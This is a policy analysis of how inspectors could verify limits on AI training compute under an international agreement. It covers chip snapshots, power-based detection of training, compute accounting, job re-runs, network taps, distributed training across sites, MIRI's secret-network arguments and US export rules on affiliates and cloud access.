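In Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The host would have to keep enough information about every training run to prove how the weights were trained. Inspectors would take the snapshots from a sample of chips and check that each came from a declared and permitted run, for example by repeating a short stretch of the training. A snapshot that matched no declared run would reveal a hidden one. Shavit also wanted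 governments to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could train on chips without this software.

Pausing a run around a visit would not defeat this method, because the snapshots would come from the weeks between visits. If a forbidden run used 60 per cent of the chips' time, five snapshots from random moments would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one from the run. If it used only 1 per cent, inspectors would need about 300, as with replica servers. The chips would have to save snapshots at different and unpredictable times. If they all saved at midnight, the host could pause the run just before then every night.

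The host could try to alter the software or feed it false weights. Inspectors would also need somewhere to repeat the training. They could not rely on the host's computers, and the host would not want its model on the inspectors' computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust, but say this would be difficult.

Later proposals would put the snapshot function in a separate device, so that it could be added to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor called a FlexHEG that would sit beside an AI chip, save copies of its memory and compare them with the work the host had declared. It could come in an enclosure that destroyed the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years.

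Some of the parts existed by 2025. Baker and colleagues note that some security features are already common in AI chips, such as checks on a chip's software when it starts and protection for data while the chip processes it. But their list of open problems includes tamper-proof enclosures for servers, small computing clusters that both sides can secure, and ways to detect code and data that a host has designed to fool a partial rerun of its training.

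Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects readings that could help inspectors work out when a cluster had stopped and started, but not what it had been training.

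## Recording training as inference

A host that labels a forbidden training run as inference can keep it running during inspections instead of losing days to pauses. The cluster's scheduling software records each job's name, when it ran and on which chips. An operator can easily change the name, but the chips are still running training, which differs from inference in ways that instruments can detect.

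### How the two workloads differ

To answer a request, the chips run the text through the model's weights to produce one token (a word or part of a word), then repeat this for the next token. Each run through the weights is called a forward pass. Training also starts with a forward pass, but a backward pass then calculates how each weight should change, and an optimiser update changes it.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training a model on a given amount of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running it over the same text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

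| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Weights, optimiser state and intermediate results | Weights and a temporary record of each conversation |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy, among all the chips in the run | Mostly within small groups of chips |
| Power | Rises and falls in a regular rhythm | Varies irregularly with users' requests |
| Weights | Change at every step | Stay the same until the operator installs a new version |

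Power use rises and falls rhythmically during a large training run because the chips all calculate at once, then wait while they exchange results. Each cycle takes about a second. In the model of data-centre power used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), power falls by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. Chips that serve users have no shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

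### Reinforcement learning

These differences are clearest in pre-training, when a model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material through inference. It attempts a task, such as a maths problem, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely.

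Suppose producing an answer takes one unit of computation and training on it takes three. If the developer trains on every answer, generation takes 25 per cent of the operations. If it discards half the answers before training, the share rises to 40 per cent. Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of operations, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. If chips reached 10 per cent of their peak speed when generating and 40 per cent when training, generation would take 57 per cent of the chip time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second.

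Developers often use one group of chips to generate answers and another to update the weights. A host could record the first group's work as inference, which would accurately describe what those chips did. Whether this broke the agreement would depend on how the agreement was worded. If only weight updates counted towards a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that spent 40 per cent of its operations on generation could use 1.67 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

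The agreement could instead count as training all computation whose output is used in training. Inspectors would then have to find out where the output went. One clue is that chips generating answers for reinforcement learning need new weights regularly, perhaps every few minutes, while chips serving users may keep the same weights for weeks. The rule would also need a limit, because companies may train on conversations that users had with a model months earlier, and it would be odd to count the whole chat service as a training run.

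*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because developers can now make a finished model more capable by using more computation for each answer. An agreement that limited only training would not restrict that improvement, even if every host labelled its work honestly.

### Recognising training from measurements

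In 2026 three teams tested whether inspectors could recognise training without seeing any code or data. Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors already built into Nvidia's chips. They recorded nine readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the chip. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to separate training from everything else.

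Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made five-second recordings. They ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and tested their classifier on models left out of its training data. The optimiser update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because it mostly moves data in and out of memory and so draws less power than the steps around it.

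Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. The frequency of a real training run's power signal drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. They used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a faint signal as its frequency changes. Their simulated sites also ran a few small training jobs in the background, so the method had to distinguish the large run from these.

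| Experiment | Measurement | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in a power cable, 10 million times a second | 930 ordinary recordings and 680 disguised ones, from one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
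| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site, 20 times a second | Simulated | At least 96% detected within five minutes | 27% detected within five minutes, at least 87% within a day |

All three teams tried to defeat their own detectors by disguising these signals, as an operator might. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The most effective disguise against Kimpson and colleagues' method needed 93 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model, though they measured this only on a very small model.

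In 2024 Scher and Thiergart worried that a host might avoid detection by making training just 20 per cent slower. The newer results suggest a larger slowdown, but a state with enough chips could still accept it. With 93 per cent more computation, a 30-day run would take 58 days. Someone may also find a disguise that needs less extra computation than the ones these teams thought of.

False alarms would be a problem at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training, so it might flag 3,000 chips at any moment at an honest site with 100,000. Kimpson and colleagues allowed one false alarm in every hundred five-minute periods, or about three a day. They cut this to three in 2,000 simulated days by combining each day's evidence.

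Their simulation may overstate the detector's accuracy, however, because they had no real measurements of inference to check it against. They warn that some permitted inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a rhythm like that of training. The detector could also miss reinforcement learning during its generating stage, which may have no steady rhythm.

Inspectors would also have to trust the instruments. Rahman and Tajdari's readings pass through software that the host controls, so the host could falsify them unless the chips had special protection. An inspectorate could install and seal its own power meter instead. For Kimpson and colleagues' method, the meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. No team has yet published a test of such a meter on a real data centre with thousands of chips.

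### Compute accounting

Even a perfectly disguised training run takes up chip time, so inspectors can expose it by accounting for a site's compute, without having to recognise the run as training. UNSCOM used similar accounting to expose Iraq's false story about growth media. The computation a site can perform, like the size of a single run, is chips × peak operations per second per chip × time × utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved. A site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can perform about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. For comparison, a US executive order withdrawn in January 2025 had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

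If the host diverts 20 per cent of the site's computation to a hidden run, the run gets about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. If inspectors can account for all but 5 per cent of the computation, a run small enough to hide in that 5 per cent takes about 19 months to reach the same total.

| Share that inspectors cannot account for | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with 100,000 chips | With 1 million chips |
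|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 5% | 19 months | 2 months |
| 1% | 8 years | 10 months |

An error that would be tolerable at one site could be much too large across a country's whole stock of chips. The required accuracy also rises as training becomes more efficient. Accounting at one site would miss any work the host sent to another.

#### The trouble with utilisation

Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to check because, according to Baker and colleagues, it varies from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the software. If inspectors assumed 40 per cent in the example above and the chips achieved 50 per cent, the host would have 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month that the inspectors had not counted.

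Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the host ran its declared jobs as efficiently as possible, then calculating how many chip-hours those jobs would have needed. Suppose the host declares 10²⁵ FLOP of inference in a month. At 40 per cent utilisation, this would take 6.9 million of the 72 million chip-hours available. But inference is often inefficient. If an honest host managed only 10 per cent utilisation, it would have used 27.8 million chip-hours, and inspectors would find nearly 21 million that they couldn't explain.

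A dishonest host could claim to be just as inefficient and use those 21 million hours for training, which would amount to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. To tell the two hosts apart, inspectors would need a good estimate of the highest utilisation possible for that model on those chips. Making that estimate is as unsolved a problem as predicting how much power a job should use.

Chips also repeat some calculations on purpose during training, because recomputing an intermediate result can be more efficient than keeping it in memory. The chips then perform more operations than the job strictly requires, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a host might use the difference to hide other work. Baker and colleagues propose capping how much repetition a host may claim.

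#### Bills and users

Cloud companies already keep some of the records needed for compute accounting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that they use the same formula to calculate how much computation each customer used, then check the total against the chip-hours on the customer's bills. If a company can't measure utilisation, it can assume a standard figure or estimate it from power use. Avellar and Grunewald think this could start within about a year but rate it only moderately effective, since a sophisticated host could get around it.

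Bills are useful evidence when the customer is independent of the host, because the customer has its own copy and a reason to complain if it pays for chips it didn't get. A company that serves its own model to the public has no such bills. Inspectors could instead check whether it has enough users to account for the inference it records.

If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to read or write 5 × 10¹³ tokens, or about 200 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. If the site exchanged only 2 terabytes with the outside world that month, the host would have to explain what the chips had been doing. It might have an honest explanation, because some models write long notes, which users never receive, before they reply. Inspectors would then want to see a sample of the notes.

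### Re-running a sample of jobs

Accounting works only if the declared jobs are real. To check this, inspectors can choose some of them at random and repeat them on computers they trust. For inference, they run the declared model on a sample of users' requests and see whether it gives the recorded answers. For training, they repeat part of the run from one checkpoint and see whether they reach the next. If 20 per cent of the inference records were false, and re-running always exposed a false one, 14 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

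The host has to keep the model, code, data, requests and answers until the inspectors have chosen what to re-run. Baker and colleagues expect the storage to be cheap. Even an honest re-run may give a slightly different answer, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time and the rounding differences build up. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove this variation from inference at low cost. For training, they think inspectors may have to decide how large a difference to accept.

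Inspectors also have to choose the hardware for the re-run. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that a re-run on identical chips can show precisely how the host produced an output, but that inspectors would then rely on the host's own technology to catch it lying. He proposes isolating a copy of the host's system and running further checks on separate equipment that the inspectors control. Simulating the host's chips on other hardware would avoid the problem, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real chips.

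A successful re-run shows that the declared model gives the declared answer, but not how much chip time the host spent on the job, so a host could overstate the chip time a real job used. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs and checking the code for unnecessary work, though they expect checking the code to be difficult.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check than pre-training. One defence against forged training records is to make the host train on its data in a random order that it can't choose. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the data during training, so it can't be shuffled in advance. Inspectors would also have to verify how the host generated the data.

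Scher and Thiergart say a host could start keeping the necessary records in less than a year, though the re-running would have to wait for a data centre that both sides trust. Researchers have tested some defences against forged training records, but Baker and colleagues call the experiments limited and accept that someone may invent new ways to forge the records.

### Tapping the network

A host could later prepare false records if nobody had kept a copy of what its computers sent. Inspectors could make that copy using network taps, which are devices that read the data passing along a cable. They could place the taps between the chips or on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world.

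Taps between chips would reveal more, since they could show whether the chips were exchanging training updates. But manufacturers often build the fastest links into the same package as the chips, so Baker and colleagues expect that tapping all of these links would require new hardware. To keep errors small, inspectors might need a tap or sensor for every chip, which could mean millions of devices. The host would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys.

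Taps on the outside cables would be fewer and easier to add to an existing building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that calculate a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short string of characters computed from data, and even a tiny change in the data changes the string. The inspectorate could keep the hashes while the host kept the data. If an inspector later asked for last Tuesday's traffic, the host could not substitute a false version, because its hash would not match.

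*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines such taps with re-running. Each side would supply its own computers for the re-run, and the two sides would compare results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. The design is at an early stage, and Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and invites specialists to point out its mistakes.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead uses the taps to limit what a host can gain from a hidden run. Inspectors pick an output at random, and the host must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would predict it. A better prediction leaves less room in the traffic for anything else, such as the weights of a secretly trained model.

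The limit on unexplained outbound data would have to be very strict. If a site sent out 200 terabytes a month and inspectors could explain all but 1 per cent of it, the unexplained part would be large enough for ten copies of a model the size of Solar Open. To keep a single copy from leaving within a year, the unexplained share would have to stay below about 0.01 per cent. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building.

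### Customers' data and trade secrets

An honest host has good reasons to object to these checks. The requests that inspectors would re-run may contain medical records, legal advice or a company's business plans, and the people who wrote them never agreed to share them with arms control inspectors. Re-running would also expose code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart think a government may guard as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

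Power measurements expose less, but they can still leak information about a model. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, weights or training data. However, Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and some of its weights. A meter that reads a whole site's power a few times a second would probably reveal much less than a probe that reads one chip's cable 10 million times a second, so a host should find the meter easier to accept.

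The usual proposal for re-running jobs is a small computing centre that both sides guard. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and protect the computers, while the host controls all outside connections and searches people as they leave. The inspectors might learn only whether a job matched its record. For cases where they need to see the data themselves, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a supervised room from which they could take away only what they remember. That may be acceptable for a list of training jobs, but patients might reasonably object to inspectors reading their records.

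The host could ask to exempt its most sensitive work from re-running, but exempt work would count the same as work that inspectors cannot explain. With 100,000 chips, exempting 5 per cent of the computation would allow a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 months, and exempting 20 per cent would allow one in five months.

Inspectors might still accept an exemption if the host ran that work on small groups of chips whose outside connections were too slow for a large pre-training run. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could enforce such limits with existing network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing any code. But the limits might rule out permitted work with images or video, which needs faster connections than text. They would also be weaker against reinforcement learning, because chips that generate answers need little contact with one another. A slow connection would mainly delay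 the delivery of new weights. At 1 gigabit per second, the weights of a model the size of Solar Open would take about 27 minutes to arrive.

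## Shifting work to affiliated sites

An inspector can count every chip at a declared data centre and re-run its jobs without learning anything about other data centres. A host could therefore keep the declared site compliant and do forbidden work at an affiliated site that the host might not own.

| Link to the second site | Example | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The host's subsidiary runs it | Share registers and company accounts |
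| Cloud contract | The host rents chips there from an unrelated company | Invoices and access logs |
| Joint venture | The host and a partner each own part of it | Shareholder agreements and board minutes |
| State direction | A ministry tells a university or another company to do the work | Budget transfers and staff who change employer |

State direction would be the hardest link to prove, because the organisations may share no contract or shareholder and the government may keep its orders secret.

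### Moving a run between declared sites

Suppose a host has declared two sites with 10,000 chips each. The first is secretly training a forbidden model and the second serves users. When inspectors announce a visit to the first, the host sends the latest checkpoint to the second and redirects users' requests to the first. The inspectors then find chips doing genuine inference. The host loses about half an hour of training with each move, compared with the three days it might lose by pausing.

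Moving work to a second site requires enough suitable chips there and leaves traces at both sites. User traffic moves to a different site on the same day that a large file crosses the network. The operator also has to disguise or explain the new work at the second site. If inspectors collected logs from every declared site as soon as they announced a visit to one, they could look for jobs that had moved between sites. Inspecting all declared sites simultaneously would leave no declared site to move the run to. Simultaneous inspections also expose borrowed chips.

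### Dividing a run among several sites

A host could instead divide a run so that each site's share stays below a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank transactions to stay below the reporting threshold. Its example is a developer that spreads a run across several cloud companies. If the agreement limits the total size of a run, this is a violation that no single site's records will show.

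Ordinary training exchanges too much data for a long-distance connection. A family of methods called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication", reduces the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange only the changes to their models' weights, often compressed, and combine them.

If the chips wait during each exchange, the share of time they spend computing is:

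U = H × s / (H × s + D / b)

Here H is the number of steps between exchanges, s is the time per step, D is the size of the update and b is the speed of the connection. The table applies this to a model with 72.7 billion weights, 40 seconds per step and a 100 megabit per second connection. It counts only the time to send the update.

| What each site sends | Time to send it | Share of time computing |
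|---|---|---|
| Full update after every step | 6.5 hours | 0.2% |
| Full update every 30 steps | 6.5 hours | 5% |
| Update compressed 146 times, every 30 steps | 2.7 minutes | 88% |

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model is usually somewhat worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. With a connection of 100 megabits per second, ordinary training kept the chips busy 1 per cent of the time and DiLoCo 36 per cent. After training on the same amount of text, the DiLoCo model predicted new text slightly less well than the ordinarily trained one.

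#### The largest runs so far

Several groups have openly trained models on scattered computers connected over the internet. The table gives the estimated size of each run, based on six operations per weight for every token of text.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Computers | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14, with 8 chips each | Computing 82% of the time |
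| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not stated | Not stated |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at once, most with 8 chips | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 over the whole run | 63% of a central cluster's output per unit of computing power |

The first three rows come from *Covenant-72B*, by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), who trained the largest of these models. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which was trained for 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics chips. Its efficiency figure of 63 per cent is not comparable with the others, because chips can be busy all the time while the model learns less from each operation.

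Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. But its training run used only about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP that the most powerful models of 2024 required. The connections used in the run may also have been faster than the stated upload limit of 110 megabits per second. The compression settings imply an update of about 2 gigabytes, which would take 145 seconds to send at that speed, but Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The limit may have applied to each chip instead of each computer.

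These projects were public, and Covenant-72B left a lot of evidence. Participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a public blockchain recorded who took part. A secret run would have to avoid such services or rely on their operators to keep quiet.

#### What the large laboratories say

Large laboratories have a different reason to divide their runs, which is to limit the damage from hardware failures. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) split training among groups of chips that do not wait for one another, and the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of failures among 2.4 million chips, 16 groups kept 86 per cent of the cluster's time productive, compared with 40 per cent for a single group. But the team's actual experiments used thousands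 of chips, far fewer than Meta's test of replicas.

Sevilla and Troynikov of Epoch AI judged that a developer could lay 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre to connect 23 large data centres and train on all of them at once. A state with fast links between its own data centres could therefore split a training run among them much more efficiently than volunteers with home internet connections could.

### MIRI's argument about secret networks

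The host could also move the work to undeclared sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has made the most detailed case that inspectors would discover a large network of such sites.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A secret network of smaller clusters would break the agreement, but each cluster on its own would look like one that needs no registration.

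In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated how much training a network of small sites could do. Each site had at most the computing power of 16 H100s and a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and the run could last about two years.

| Training achieved | Small sites needed | Cost of hardware | Central run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
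| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column is lower for big networks mainly because small sites have little memory, so they have to train a small model on far more text than is efficient. Rahman concludes that secret networks could produce models as capable as the current frontier, but the simulation does not support this well. Its largest network would match a central run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Rahman regards the measure as too pessimistic for moderate excesses of text, but the largest network's ratio of text to model size would be 51 times the efficient ratio.

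The simulation also relies on extrapolation. Its main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman applies them to as many as 250 times that number.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives three reasons such a network would not stay secret. Governments would register nearly all existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few to hide. Technicians would have to visit every site, and some would report it, especially if the agreement protected and rewarded them. A challenge inspection of one site might also turn up evidence that led to the others.

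MIRI also wants owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so without this rule a site could hold a much larger model and still stay within the limit on computing power. Rahman estimates that the rule would force a secret network to use about five times as many sites for an equally good model and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half.

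#### Are there enough chips to miss?

According to MIRI's post, a secret network would probably need "tens of thousands of nodes", meaning separate sites. The largest network in Rahman's main results has 4,706 sites. The memory rule would not enlarge that network, because each site already consists of 16 H100s.

Smaller training runs need far fewer sites. Two sites with 32 chips between them would be enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's own proposed treaty. If a country has a million AI chips and 1 per cent are missing from the register, those 10,000 chips would be too few for the 4,706-site network, which needs about 75,000, but they would be about 18 times as many as the 34-site network needs.

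A state hiding from foreign inspectors would not have to accept such small sites or slow connections, because it could enlist the police and the electricity supplier, which a company hiding from its own government has to worry about. With ordinary efficiency, 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days, and the state could split them between two secret sites of 5,000 chips, the size that worries Scher and Thiergart. Each site would draw more than 6 megawatts, so foreign intelligence might notice it, but there would be only two to find. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

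#### Are there enough people to talk?

If each of n people independently has a chance q of reporting the network, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for sampled servers. The table assumes one technician for every ten sites and leaves out the people who buy the chips or write the software.

| Network | Technicians | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
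|---|---|---|---|
| 34 sites | 4 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 170 sites (34 × 5, for the memory rule) | 17 | 16% | 2% |
| 4,706 sites | 471 | 99% | 38% |

The argument works for a large network of people who might talk, but it is much weaker for a small one, or for a state that uses soldiers and tells them little about what the machines do. Baker and colleagues likewise say the value of a whistleblower programme depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

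Rahman's ratings are more cautious than MIRI's post. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups but "low" against states. Chip registration with location checks, the memory rule and challenge inspections each get a "medium" against states. Rahman thinks that together they could still reveal a secret network, and that a longer run gives each more time to work.

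A challenge inspection requires someone to suspect a particular place. UNSCOM could visit undeclared sites anywhere in Iraq but depended on foreign intelligence to choose them. Rahman cites the New START inspections as a precedent, but those were routine visits. Inspectors who found one site would also have to move quickly. A network can continue training after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

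MIRI's researchers disagree somewhat about what else might help. Barnett suggests in *The Closing Window* (2026) that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, but concedes that a competent host might defeat this. Rahman rates this method "very low" even against companies, because most internet traffic is encrypted and a site could train over an average American household connection with enough spare bandwidth to disguise its traffic pattern. Barnett's other options are to lower the size at which clusters must be registered, which would require inspecting many more buildings, or to give the search to intelligence agencies.

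### Rules that follow control

If an agreement sets a separate limit for each building, a host can get around it by using more buildings. A limit on the developer and everyone it controls would prevent this, but negotiators would have to define control. American export law contains two recent attempts to do so.

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods. Before 2025, these restrictions did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless the list named it too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, usually called the Affiliates Rule, would automatically extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations.

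According to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the Affiliates Rule adds stakes together, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another would fall under the restrictions. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owned 60 per cent of a holding company, and the holding company owned half of a data centre, the rule would cover the data centre.

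This test is fairly easy to apply but also easy to avoid. Because it depends on ownership rather than control, it would miss a parent company that held 49 per cent of the shares and had the right to appoint the board. An AI agreement that copied the test would cover subsidiaries and some joint ventures, but not a site that the host used through a contract or a ministry's orders.

The Affiliates Rule is not in force. Commerce published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it for a year from 10 November. Shortly before the year ended, it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without changing the rule, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to a trade truce in which China paused its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals. If an AI agreement put its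 definition of control in the treaty text, one government could not suspend that definition alone as part of a trade deal.

#### Following the customer

A second American rule deals with cloud contracts. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and nearby countries grew to meet the demand, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip diversion, rented out computing power in this way (The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)).

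The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, and access through an intermediary. Chips already in a data centre may need a new authorisation if their use changes.

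The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s by MIRI's figures. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, including sites that share work over a network, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A customer therefore could not avoid the threshold by renting 400 H100s at each of two linked sites. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

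An AI agreement could borrow all of these features, though the threshold would be high for a treaty. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s could perform nearly 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. According to the lawyers' summaries, the threshold also applies to each restricted company separately, so a government might direct ten companies with different owners to each rent just under the limit. To catch this, inspectors would have to show that the ten companies were working on the same model.

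### Comparing declarations and keeping running totals

Inspectors could look for divided runs by combining the declarations from all sites. Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer declares 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training at its own site in January, the same at a subsidiary's site in February and the same on rented chips in March. No site exceeds the limit, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

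The developer could claim that these were three different models. To check, the inspectorate could require every declaration to include hashes of the checkpoints at the start and end of training. If February's run started where January's finished, February's starting hash would match January's final hash, and inspectors would count the two as one run. If a developer changed the file slightly to alter the hash, inspectors who repeated the start of February's training would find that the model was already substantially trained.

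A second running total, kept for each developer and its affiliates, would not depend on model names. Inspectors could use it to decide whose checkpoints to examine first, but it would be too crude to serve as a limit by itself, because an honest laboratory may run thousands of small experiments that add up to a large total.

Inspectors could also compare two parties' accounts of the same work, as the UN did when it required both Iraq and the exporting countries to report sales. If a cloud company declared that it had rented 2 million chip-hours to a developer, and the developer declared only 1.5 million, one of them would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could likewise compare two sites' declarations of large data transfers between them. These comparisons are most useful when the parties have different interests or answer to different governments. If a state ordered two domestic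 companies to submit the same false figures, inspectors would have to rely on compute accounting at each site instead.

None of these totals includes work at an undeclared site. Inspectors might still detect that work if the host brought the finished model to a declared site. They could ask for the training history of every large model running there. If a capable model had no history, or far too little training to explain its abilities, that would suggest it had been trained elsewhere. The host could claim to have copied it from a foreign developer, so inspectors would need to compare its weights with those of published models. If the host kept and used the model only at the secret site, inspectors would find no such clue at its declared sites.
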